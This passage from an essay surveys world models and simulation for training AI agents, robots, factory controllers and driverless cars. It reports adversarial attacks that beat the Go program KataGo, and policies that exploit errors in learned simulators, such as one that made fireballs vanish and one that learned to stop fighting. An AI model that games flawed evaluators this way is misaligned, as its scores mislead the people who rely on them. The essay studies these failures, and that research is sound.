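Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after KataGo had practised on many more such positions. A new adversary won 91 per cent of games against it at a moderate level of search, using a trick that did not involve a ring. They also ran nine rounds in which they trained an adversary to find a weakness and then trained KataGo against that adversary. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computation as the resulting version of KataGo, beat it in 81 per cent of games. That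 attack mostly failed when KataGo searched eight times as many positions, but another adversary still won 42 per cent of games at a much higher level of search. Finally, they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, and it lost 78 per cent of games to a ring attack. Since changing the network did not help, they suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because playing only against an equal does little to make a program explore.

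These results suggest that even vast experience does not guarantee good predictions. KataGo's experience was free of simulation error, but it did not include the situations that mattered. The results also show a weakness of frozen models, since a person who had lost to the ring once would watch for it in the next game, whereas KataGo's weights stay the same until its developers retrain it. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute. They suggest, but did not test, updating the program while its opponents are still learning to beat it.

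### Learning the rules from play

In most environments, an agent isn't given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which plans much as AlphaZero does but has to learn what its moves will lead to. One part of its network turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A third part estimates from any hidden state which moves are promising and how well the game is likely to go. The tree search runs entirely on these hidden states.

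To train the model, MuZero takes a position from a game it has actually played and feeds in the next five moves of that game. It compares the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities with what happened and with what the search had recommended, then adjusts all three parts of the model together. The hidden state does not have to resemble a board, so the model can ignore any detail that does not affect the score. This saves a great deal of capacity for an agent that is much smaller than its world.

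MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games. In Go, its learned model worked well even in searches much longer than those used in training. MuZero trained with about a tenth of a second of search per move, but increasing this to ten seconds improved its play as much as it improved AlphaZero's. In the Atari games, extra search stopped helping at about 100 simulated continuations per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may have been less accurate there.

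MuZero played real games throughout its training, so it fits Javed's recommendation that agents should learn from simulators they make themselves. The early Dreamer agents fit it too. They train a policy on sequences of events generated by a learned model, and the policy then acts without search. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third Dreamer was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, with no human examples. Every copy found diamonds within 100 million steps of play.

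### Dreamer 4

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 to play Minecraft without access to the game itself. They gave it 2,541 hours of recorded play, including the players' mouse movements and key presses. Its task was to get a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or roughly 24,000 actions. The player has to chop wood, make a series of increasingly advanced tools, and dig deep underground. Each game takes place in a new, randomly generated world.

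Training had three phases:

1. The world model learned to predict the next video frame, in compressed form, from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The agent learned to imitate the players at 20 smaller tasks, such as making a particular tool, and to predict when a task had succeeded.
3. The policy practised inside the world model. Each imagined sequence started from a recorded scene, and the policy improved by trial and error on the predicted rewards, with a penalty for straying far from its imitation of the players.

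Hafner and colleagues then ran the finished agent in 1,000 real games of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and obtained diamonds in 0.7 per cent. A rival agent, based on a large pretrained model of images and text, imitated the same recordings and made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. An older agent that had learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube videos rarely made anything more advanced than sticks. Practice in the learned simulator also beat imitation alone when both started from the same world model, and the advantage was larger on harder tasks.

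This is one of the most direct tests of the claim so far. Sutton and Javed would expect an agent to need outcomes of its own actions, and Dreamer 4 had none until its training was over. It still learned to do things in new worlds better than agents that only copied people, so the strong reading is wrong about Minecraft, at least for tasks as long as making an iron pickaxe. The diamonds are weaker evidence because the agent got them in only about seven of 1,000 games, or one for every forty iron pickaxes. Minecraft is also less open than its endless landscapes suggest, because the rules for breaking a block or smelting iron are the same in every world, and 2,541 hours of play cover them many times over.

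In another test, a person tried 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's simulator, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. Only five could be completed in the best earlier model of Minecraft, which tended to generate large structures that nobody had built after the player placed a few blocks. But Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and the items a player is carrying sometimes change over time.

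The recordings also bear on Rafiee and Sutton's argument that watching is not enough. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the model on all the video but removed most of the records of the players' actions. With 100 hours of recorded actions, the model predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as with all 2,541 hours. Even when it had action records only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape, it could predict much of what actions would do in two very different regions it had seen only on video. The model needed some information about actions, but only a small amount, and that information came from other people's actions.

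### How small errors add up

Long plans are hard for a learned model because an error at one step affects later steps. The simulation lemma bounds the total error. A policy's value is the discounted sum of its rewards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount rate is γ, this value is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

Suppose also that the model predicts rewards correctly but is slightly wrong about the probabilities of the next state. For any situation and action, it puts at most a share ε (epsilon) of the probability on the wrong next state. This share is the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the truth. For example, if a door opens on 90 per cent of attempts and the model predicts 89.9 per cent, the distance is 0.001.

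If the model is wrong about a step, the most it can get wrong is everything that comes afterwards, which is worth at most γ/(1 − γ), or 99. The chance of this is at most ε, so the expected error from a single step is at most γε/(1 − γ), or 0.099. The model can be wrong at every step, and with discounting the whole future counts as 1/(1 − γ), or 100, steps. The total is

error in the predicted value ≤ γε/(1 − γ)² = (0.99 × 0.001)/0.01² = 9.9

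If a model misplaces one thousandth of the probability at each step, its estimate of a policy's value can therefore be wrong by almost a tenth of the maximum. Because of the square in the formula, the possible error grows quickly as the horizon lengthens. With γ = 0.9, the same model's error would be at most 0.09 out of a maximum of 10, or less than 1 per cent.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this calculation counts some probability more than once. When an imagined course of events has already departed from the real one, it cannot depart from it a second time. With ε = 0.02, the standard formula allows an error of 198 on a scale that ends at 100. Their corrected bound is

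1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

The bound gives 66 in that case and 9.0 in the earlier one. They also show that no tighter bound is possible, because one example reaches it. In that example, an agent is in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, so the state's true value is 100. In the model, the agent has a one in a thousand chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward and no way out. The value under the model is therefore 91, which is 9 below the true value.

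An agent that uses the model to choose its policy can lose up to twice the bound. The model may undervalue the best policy by 9 and overvalue a worse one by 9, leading the agent to prefer the worse one. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better analysis cannot remove the problem, and that progress requires changing what the model is trained to get right.

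### Why planners find the errors

The lemma describes the worst case, but even errors that average out to zero across all plans can mislead a planner, because it picks the plan with the highest prediction. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible plans, each truly worth 50, and its model's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 3. The average prediction will be close to 50, but the highest will typically be almost 60. The agent picks that plan and gets 50. The more plans it searches, the more its choice depends on the model's overestimates.

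Learning makes this worse because training can lead a policy to exploit the errors. *World Models* (2018) describes an agent that practised in a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent discovered a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing and sometimes made a half-formed fireball disappear. This did not work in the real game. The model had learned from recorded play that did not include those movements, so it predicted their effects wrongly. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), reports that policies trained in one version of the model usually got a perfect score there but did worse than random play in the real game.

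*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. It also derives a planning horizon within which an agent is safe under a weaker definition that tolerates some exploitation.

An agent trained in a learned simulator may have no way of noticing from inside it that it is getting worse at the real game. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) trained a policy in a learned simulator of a battle game with ten heroes. At one stage the policy won far fewer real games because it was learning to stop fighting. None of the simulator measurements the researchers checked, including reward and deaths, had a correlation with real victories stronger than 0.37, where 0 means no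 relation and 1 a perfect one. The numbers of kills and deaths in real games had correlations of 0.84 and 0.82.

The remedy was to retrain the simulator repeatedly on the policy's most recent real games, an approach that goes back to Sutton's Dyna algorithm. The new games corrected the simulator in the situations that the policy had begun to seek out. A second safeguard kept the policy close to the best version so far, which a new version could replace only by winning real games. This strongly supports the weak reading, since the simulator was useful for practice but only real outcomes could show when it was wrong.

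Other precautions reduce the need for real outcomes. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes systems that start imagined sequences from recorded moments, so that errors have less time to grow. Other systems accept imagined data only where the model seems reliable. This filter can discard useful practice if it is too strict or admit nonsense if it is too loose, and according to the survey, passing it does not prove that the policy will do better in reality. Dreamer 4 takes similar precautions by starting from recorded moments and penalising the policy for straying from human play.

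Planning only a few steps ahead also helps. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested an agent that does this and makes a new plan at every step. On a benchmark where it had to swing up a two-part pendulum, its predicted rewards stayed close to the actual ones. Each new observation replaces the imagined state with the real one, so an error cannot build up for long.

### Language models as simulators

A language model can serve as the simulator when an environment communicates in text. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two fairly small language models to predict how such an environment would respond to an agent's next action. The models learned from tens of thousands of recorded attempts at each kind of task by GPT-4o, a larger model. In a simulated household, where the agent might have to cool a cup and put it in a coffee machine, both models predicted more than 99.7 per cent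 of responses word for word. In a web shop, where the agent had to find and buy a product that met certain requirements, they got 77 to 79 per cent right.

Li and colleagues tested whether the errors added up by letting agents carry out whole tasks in the simulator, then replaying the same actions in the actual environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the success rate of agents that worked in the actual environment from the start. The average ratio was 96 to 98 per cent in the household and 67 to 76 per cent in the shop, depending on the simulator. The shop figure is higher than the step-by-step accuracy there would suggest. If every wrong prediction ruined the attempt, a simulator that was right 79 per cent of the time would get through ten steps less than one time in ten. Many of the errors must have been harmless, such as listing the wrong lamp on a page where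 the agent was looking for shoes.

Search results caused most of the simulator's problems in the shop. The simulator can learn the rule for what happens after a click on "buy", but it has to make up the stock. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 56 per cent to nearly 100. That single real observation supplied the facts that the simulator could not have worked out, and it could predict the rest. The courier's employer could similarly enter the bridge closure into the street map each morning.

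The simulators also did worse with unfamiliar agents, much as KataGo did with strange opponents. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than the one that had produced the training data, took actions that rarely appeared in the records. In simulated science experiments, its ratio was 49 per cent. It rose to 81 per cent when the simulator had trained on a more varied set of records, with the same number of attempts made by four different agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini.

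All of these environments, including the shop, are programs whose rules did not change during the study. The high scores therefore don't show how long a language model would keep predicting a real shop correctly as its stock and customers changed. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* makes the related point that the study does not address Sutton's main concern, learning continually without forgetting.

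The simulators were useful within those limits. Agents that had learned from 1,000 simulated successes at the science tasks did about as well as agents that had learned from 1,000 real ones. In the shop, where a purchase is final, Li and colleagues had agents try each purchase in the simulator first and go ahead only if it predicted success. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 18 to 33 per cent with up to two checks, but only to 26 per cent with up to 50. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the repeated checks changing the agent's behaviour, which made the simulator's predictions match the real shop less well.

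## Robots and industrial controllers trained in simulation

Video games and simulated web shops are themselves programs, so a learned model could in principle reproduce them exactly, but nobody can exactly model a rubber fingertip pressing on a plastic cup. Engineers still train many robots in simulation, because a simulated robot can't hurt anyone and a computer can run thousands of them at once. However, a policy that does well in the simulator may do badly on the real machine, a problem known as the reality gap.

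### Where the gap comes from

The term "reality gap" goes back at least to 1995, when Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey used it in a paper about evolving controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulation. The controllers worked on the real robot when the simulator's random noise was about as large as the noise in the real sensors and motors. They did worse when the simulator had much less or much more noise.

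*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), uses the words slightly differently. It calls the difference in a policy's performance the "performance gap", and uses "reality gap" only for the differences between the two environments that cause it. The distinction is useful because a policy trained in an inaccurate simulator can still transfer if its success doesn't depend on the things the simulator gets wrong.

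Many simulation errors arise where the robot touches something. A real fingertip deforms as it presses, and the object may stick, slip or come loose. To run fast, simulators usually reduce this to a few contact points and a simple friction law. They also tend to assume that a motor delivers the commanded force instantly, but real motors lag, gears have play, and a draining battery lowers the maximum force a joint can exert. Simulated sensors typically have simple random noise, while a real depth camera's errors follow patterns, for instance appearing along the edges of objects. Simulators also rarely model how machines wear out and heat up.

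*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that leaves out most of the physics. An agent plays Atari games on another computer, watching through a camera and pressing keys through an electronic keyboard. With this equipment, an agent trained in the usual way, inside the simulated game, did far worse than a human player. Another agent, trained with the camera and keyboard from the start, reached about 49 per cent of human performance after 10 million steps. The games were the same in both settings, so the poor performance must have come from how the agent saw and acted.

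Some tasks avoid most of these problems. Figure trained a humanoid robot to walk in simulation, and the real robot then walked without any adjustments, according to Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*. Hammering a nail is much harder to transfer because the simulator has to model the forces between hand and hammer accurately. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, explained the difference: "the floor doesn't do anything". Aljalbout and colleagues report that policies trained in simulation have also beaten human champions at drone racing.

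Training can also make the gap worse, because a policy learns to rely on whatever works in the simulator. Suppose a robot has to get a block to a mark 17 centimetres away as fast as possible. If it lets go of the block at 1 metre per second, the block slides a distance of

speed² / (2 × μ × g)

where μ (mu) is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The simulator's table has a μ of 0.3, so the block slides 17 centimetres and stops on the mark. Trial and error will find this shove, because it is quicker than pushing the block all the way. But if the real table has a μ of 0.2, the block slides 26 centimetres and misses. Pushing it all the way would have worked on both tables, but nothing in the simulator rewarded the slower method.

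A policy can also exploit simulator behaviour that does not occur in reality. For example, some physics programs throw two objects apart when they overlap slightly, and a policy might learn to fling objects that way. The agent that learned to make fireballs disappear exploited a learned simulator in much the same way.

### Ways to narrow the gap

The most direct remedy is to measure the real system, which engineers call system identification. In the example, somebody shoves the real block, sees that it slides 26 centimetres and solves the formula for friction:

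μ = 1² / (2 × 9.8 × 0.26) ≈ 0.2

For a whole robot, engineers record its movements and search for values of mass, delay and friction that make the simulated movements match. This does not help if the simulator's equations are wrong, since no choice of mass will make a rigid simulated arm bend. Engineers can then train a neural network to predict the simulator's remaining error and add the correction, as researchers have done for the aerodynamic forces on a fast drone.

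A simulator can also use a trained network in place of physical equations. In *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator*, Maitan, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained a network on recorded movements of a hydraulic cylinder. On a normalized scale, its typical error in predicting the cylinder's force was 0.0006, compared with 0.57 for the standard equations. They trained it on sequences of 70 predictions because a version trained to predict only one step ahead was too inaccurate over longer stretches. Even with this simulator, a controller that trained further on the hardware followed the desired force more closely than one trained only in simulation.

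Measurements also go out of date. Atoms Frontier's *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* (2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot whose left ankle has worn down by 0.2 millimetres after 1,200 hours of use. The usual precaution is domain randomisation, which changes the simulator's physical properties in each practice run. If the friction coefficient μ varies between 0.15 and 0.35, the same shove sends the block anywhere from 15 to 34 centimetres. Shoving now usually fails, so the policy learns to push the block all the way, and the real table is then one more variation of those it has practised on. But the robot will be slow even on a table where a shove would have worked.

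A policy trained with too little variation may still do well in simulation and then perform poorly on the real robot. In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a four-legged robot with either 128 or 8,192 randomised copies of its simulated environment. The two policies did about equally well in simulation, but on the real robot the one trained with 128 copies was less stable and earned much less reward.

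The blog post *Moravec’s paradox* points out that randomisation does not make a policy learn during use. Some policies can still adapt, because they take recent sensor readings as input. A robot that remembers how far the last block slid could adjust its next shove. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe how walking robots learn to do this. In simulation, a "teacher" policy receives the true friction and terrain, and a "student" learns to match it using only its recent joint angles and movements. On the real robot, the student's parameters stay frozen while its behaviour changes with the ground, much as a language model adapts to the text in its input. But it can adapt only to the kinds of variation that somebody put into the simulator, which won't include a worn ankle if the engineer never thought of one.

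A different approach is to build the simulator from a real place. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong et al., 2026) describes a program that turns one video of a tabletop into a simulated copy, called a digital twin. The program picks out each object, generates a 3D shape for it and uses an AI model to estimate physical properties such as weight and friction. This takes about five minutes per object. The program can then generate "digital cousins", such as a mug with a different handle, to add variety while keeping the objects realistic.

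Ranawaka and colleagues tested the cousins with a two-armed robot trained entirely in simulation. After training on a digital twin of one pot, the robot put the real pot on a stove in 91 per cent of attempts, but it succeeded in only 14 per cent with real pots it had not trained on. Adding nine cousins while keeping the total number of demonstrations the same raised these rates to 99 and 64 per cent. The cousins helped less with throwing away rubbish. When trained only on the twin, the robot succeeded in 97 per cent of simulated attempts but no real ones, and adding nine cousins raised its real success rate to 28 per cent.

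There is no general rule for how accurate a simulator has to be. argmin's *Reticulating Splines* mentions a study of autonomous driving in which a crude model of the car's motion did as well as a more accurate one. Engineers therefore have to test the policy on the real machine, or find another way to tell whether its score in simulation predicts how it will perform there.

### Predicting a success rate and predicting an order

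A simulator can be badly wrong about how often a robot's policies succeed in the real world and still rank them correctly. The ranking is enough for a company that only wants to choose the best of five policies, but a company deciding whether a robot is reliable enough to sell needs its real success rate.

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) provides the clearest test. The SO-101 is a small 3D-printed arm that costs about $120 to $150 in parts. Hickok built a digital twin of the arm and its surroundings to test five policies on tasks such as putting objects in a bin or placing one object between two others. Four were vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They had trained for these tasks on 3,629 demonstrations in which people remotely operated the simulated arm. The fifth was an agent based on the language model GPT-6.1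 Sol, which wrote code to move the arm and used one of the other four policies, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

None of the five was trained on real data from Hickok's set-up. He tested each of them on the same 45 arrangements of objects in simulation and on the real arm, in a room that was not in the training data.

| Policy | Successes in simulation (of 45) | Successes on the real arm (of 45) | Gap in percentage points |
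|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 | 31 |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 | 7 | 9 |

The policies ranked in the same order in simulation and on the real arm, but every policy did better in simulation. No single correction would turn the simulated success rates into real ones, because Galaxea 0.5 kept 80 per cent of its successes on the real arm and π0.5 kept only 36 per cent. Of the 225 pairs of attempts, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only in reality.

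Some of the gap between simulated and real results arose because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. An attempt counted as a failure if the bin moved more than half an inch, and the arm easily knocked the real bin out of place. Hickok attributes most of the poor real results on the bin tasks to this. A simulator can represent a light bin, but somebody has to enter the right weight, which is the dependence on engineers that Javed objected to.

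The matching order is decent evidence, though not conclusive. A random ranking would have had a 1 in 120 chance of matching the real one. But only one successful real attempt separated the last two policies, π0.5 with eight and MolmoAct2 with seven. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* shows that a few dozen trials establish little. A robot that succeeds in 90 per cent of 70 attempts could have a true success rate from 80.5 to 95.9 per cent. Hickok also warns that a ranking may not carry over to other set-ups. An earlier simulator, SIMPLER, ranked policies well in its original tests but agreed only weakly with real robots in a later study.

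SimFoundry made the opposite error on some tasks, underestimating how well policies performed on real robots. Ranawaka and colleagues took policies that had learned mainly from real robots and tested them in simulation. One policy, π0, stacked dishes in 100 per cent of real attempts but only 34 per cent of simulated ones. Another, GR00T N1.6, succeeded in 40 per cent of real attempts but in none of the simulated ones. The simulator overestimated GR00T N1.7, which cleared a table in 28 per cent of simulated attempts and 8 per cent of real ones.

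The rankings were good all the same. Ranawaka and colleagues measured them by the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this takes the worst case in which the simulator put it on the wrong side of another policy, and counts the difference between their real success rates. It then averages the result over all the policies. In a task of serving fruit, two of the five policies changed places. One succeeded in 4 per cent of real attempts and 20 per cent of simulated ones, and the other in 8 and 12 per cent. Each therefore has a violation of 4 points and the other three policies have none, so the average is

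(4 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 1.6 points, or 0.016

The average over seven tasks was 0.018. The mean correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.911, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the tasks compared only three policies, and three points can fall close to a line by chance.

A simulator with large errors can still rank policies correctly, because an error often affects every policy in the same direction. Similarly, an exam that is too hard lowers everybody's marks but may still put the students in the right order. The comparison is unfair, though, if some of the policies were trained in the simulator used to test them, as an exam is unfair if some students have practised on its questions.

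In SimFoundry, Ranawaka and colleagues trained two versions of the same model, π0.5, to put a marker away in a drawer. The version trained on simulated demonstrations succeeded in 60 per cent of simulated attempts and 20 per cent of real ones. The version trained on real demonstrations had the reverse results, with 20 per cent in simulation and 60 per cent in reality. A company that used the simulator to choose between them would have picked the version that did worse in reality. Each version did better in the world it had trained in, which probably also explains why simulation overestimated Hickok's policies, which had trained in it, and greatly underestimated some of Ranawaka's. A simulated ranking is therefore most reliable when all the candidates have trained in the same world.

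### A factory's heating network

The systems that industrial controllers run have fewer moving parts to simulate than a robot hand. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a research factory in Darmstadt whose heating network has a gas boiler, a heat store and two units that produce both heat and electricity. A controller has to keep the water hot enough at the lowest cost. It can save money by running the two units when electricity is expensive and storing the heat.

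The factory already had a controller that followed fixed rules written by engineers. The learned controller trained with the PPO algorithm in a detailed simulator. The engineers had calibrated the simulator with measurements from the factory, and over a two-day check its totals were within 6 per cent for electricity and 5 per cent for gas. However, several of the calibrated parameters ended up at the limits of their permitted ranges, which suggests that the model was compensating for an error elsewhere or that some measurements were wrong.

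In 90 simulated days, the learned controller produced energy for 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for the fixed rules, and its water was on average 0.9 degrees below the target, against 1.1 for the rules. In three days at the real factory, it ran stably, but its energy cost 8.6 cents, against 8.3 for the rules, and its water was 3.5 degrees below the target, against 1.1. The controller had trained to maximise a score that combines these goals as penalties. The controller's total penalty was 27 per cent smaller than the rules' in simulation but about three times as large at the factory.

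The simulator thus got both the ranking of the two controllers and the size of the difference wrong. The real factory test lasted only three days, and the controllers started from different conditions, so the small difference in cost may mean little. The larger temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss. As with the marker and the drawer, only one candidate, the learned controller, had trained in the simulator. Its training favored whatever scored well there, including behavior that scored well only because of the simulator's errors, while the other controller's rules came from engineers' knowledge of real plants.

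Some of the problems were not caused by inaccuracies in the simulator. In both settings, the learned controller kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging, never used the second electricity-producing unit, and did not take advantage of changes in electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of forecasts in the controller's input and to how the score weighted future savings. They also point out that equipment loses efficiency, owners add components, and tariffs change. After each change, someone may have to revise the simulator and retrain the controller.

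Building climate control is a more encouraging example. Lademann and colleagues, who consider such systems simpler than a factory's, cite a 2022 demonstration in which Yan Du and colleagues used reinforcement learning to manage heating and cooling in a real building. In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) note that room temperatures change slowly, which leaves several minutes to calculate each decision. A new controller can also start by only suggesting target temperatures, while the building's existing controllers carry them out. Starting this way is sensible, but neither it nor the slow pace guarantees a good transfer from simulation. The factory's heating was slow too, and the learned controller there also left the valves and pumps to the existing equipment.

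### Learning on the machine itself

If the remaining errors are hard to find, the policy can keep learning on the real machine. In more than 100 real training runs, As and colleagues studied this on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a remote-controlled race car. Each run began with a policy trained in simulation. With that policy, the arm could find a cube with its camera but often failed to pick it up, and the car tended to overshoot its parking spot. The researchers had limited the four-legged robot's range of speeds in simulation to see whether it could learn the rest on real ground.

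After about ten minutes of training, including the time people took to reset the robot, the arm picked up the cube almost every time. The car parked faster and more precisely, and the walking robot coped better with commands it had not practised.

Continuing the usual training can destroy the skill. The algorithm in the study has two networks. The critic predicts the total future reward after each action. The actor is the policy, which training adjusts towards actions that the critic rates highly. When the robot leaves the simulator, some of the critic's predictions become too high. In what As and colleagues call a downward spiral, the actor shifts towards those actions, which takes the robot into situations that the critic has had even less training on, where its predictions are worse still.

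Their remedy is to let the critic catch up before the actor changes. Suppose each update to the critic multiplies its error by a factor q below 1. After M updates, the remaining error is

q^M × original error

If q is 0.9, 90 per cent of the error still affects an actor that changes after every update, but only 12 per cent affects one that waits for 20 updates. As and colleagues used a delay of 20 updates and also made each change to the actor smaller. Without these two measures, training failed to improve the policy on any of the three robots.

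Keeping old data also helped. In some runs, half of the training examples initially came from earlier experiments, and that share fell until the robot was learning only from new experience. In others, the robot first ran its simulator-trained policy for 5 to 20 attempts without changing it, so that the critic started with some real data. The walking robot and the car needed this head start, but the arm did not.

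These results fit the weak reading well. Simulation gave the robots a useful starting policy, and a little real experience corrected it. Learning everything on real hardware takes far longer. Zhou and colleagues describe how Google and the University of California, Berkeley used 580,000 real grasps by seven robots to train a policy that succeeded in 96 per cent of tests. They also calculate that a standard Atari training run of 200 million frames would take more than 38 days at the games' normal speed.

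Some robots now improve from the work they do. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a vision-language-action model that learns from its own attempts at a task and from corrections by people who take over when it goes wrong. A second network predicts how much longer the robot will need to finish. If an action brings the end closer than expected, the training labels it "good", and the policy learns which actions go with that label. During use, the robot runs the policy with the label set to "good".

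The company reports that, on some of its hardest tasks, this more than doubled the amount of work the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failures. It also reports that the robot made espresso for 13 hours in one trial. The model learned in rounds, each a batch of new attempts followed by more training, so it was not updating while it made the coffee. That is closer to Cursor Tab's regular releases than to the constant updating that Sutton and Javed recommend.

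### The case for relying on simulation

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder has "a high degree of confidence" that robots will practise in conventional physics simulators built from real scenes. He argues from the history of language models, which first learned to imitate human text, and this left them prone to stating wrong answers with confidence. They became much more reliable with reinforcement learning, in which they practised whole problems and were scored on the result. Vedder thinks robots are still at the stage of imitation and will also need somewhere to practise, because people cannot correct them by hand on every new task.

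The shortage of real data supports him. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of to get more data* reports that the largest openly available collection of robot demonstrations contains only 3,500 hours. Figure says it generated years' worth of simulated walking in a few hours.

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) makes a similar case and says the company has already done much of it. The company, which acquired the simulation company SceniX in July 2026, turns a real task into a simulation and then varies the objects, lighting, physics and camera position. It says that policies trained without real-world data have transferred to several kinds of robot and worked for hours at a time, and that the simulator predicts which policies will do better and where they will fail. The company is describing its own technology, but its claim about relative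 performance agrees with Hickok and Ranawaka's findings.

The essay *learned sims* accepts that robots need simulators but argues that hand-built ones will become too hard to extend as robots enter more varied places, and that simulators will eventually have to learn from data, as Dreamer 4's did. This would answer Sutton's complaint that a program written by people describes only a small world. However, Hickok notes that the learned simulators available so far often predict success for attempts that failed in reality. This is probably because people mostly record robots doing a task correctly, so the training data contains few failures. A policy trained in such a simulator would also have many of these errors to exploit.

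Vedder and World Labs both start from real scenes, and World Labs checks each simulation against the real task it copies. They disagree with Sutton and Javed about what happens after training. If Vedder and World Labs are right, a robot can leave the factory with a frozen policy, because its practice in simulation will have covered the situations it meets. That seems plausible for walking, where it has largely happened, but less so for a robot that has to work in thousands of kitchens. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from the main robot-learning conference of 2026, found that such general-purpose robots were still a long way off and that researchers were divided on how to build them.

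In the best direct comparison, Ranawaka and colleagues trained π0.5 on simulated demonstrations, on real ones, and on both. On a real robot, the three versions put a marker away in 20, 60 and 92 per cent of attempts, and threw away rubbish in 20, 48 and 96 per cent. The combined version had more data, which may account for part of its lead. But the simulated data clearly added something that the 50 real demonstrations of each task lacked, even though training on simulation alone worked badly for these two tasks. Stacking dishes was easier, and the version trained only in simulation succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts.

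## Driverless cars and rare events on the road

A car cannot learn about fatal crashes by trial and error, the way one robot arm became reliable at handling a cube after ten minutes of attempts. On American roads somebody dies about once in every 92 million miles of driving, so even a large fleet gets very little experience of the crashes it most needs to avoid. Driverless car companies therefore rely on simulation and records of human driving as well as real miles. Their mistakes are unusually well documented because American regulators require them to report crashes and defects.

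### How many miles would prove a car safe

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they used a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a confidence level of 95 per cent.

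Suppose a car's true rate is r deaths per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). A clean record is convincing only if a car exactly as dangerous as the benchmark would have had little chance of achieving it by luck. If "little" means 5 per cent, then

e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover this distance. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent, instead of only showing that it is below the benchmark, would require driving until about 96 people had died, or 8.8 billion miles at the benchmark rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety before a car goes on sale.

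The formula also assumes that the driver stays the same for all 275 million miles. Strictly speaking, each new version of the software is a new driver, and the count should start again. This is a problem for Sutton and Javed, because nobody could measure the fatality rate of a car that changed its parameters on every trip. They could not answer by assuming that the changes would mostly be improvements, because the test was supposed to establish that.

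### What Waymo's cars have done so far

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading robotaxi service in the United States. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety data. They cover millions of miles a week, so the total must have passed 275 million in July.

That does not complete the RAND test, because human drivers would average about three deaths over this distance at the benchmark rate, and the difference between three deaths and one could easily be due to chance. Waymo considers the mileage too small to report a separate result for fatal crashes.

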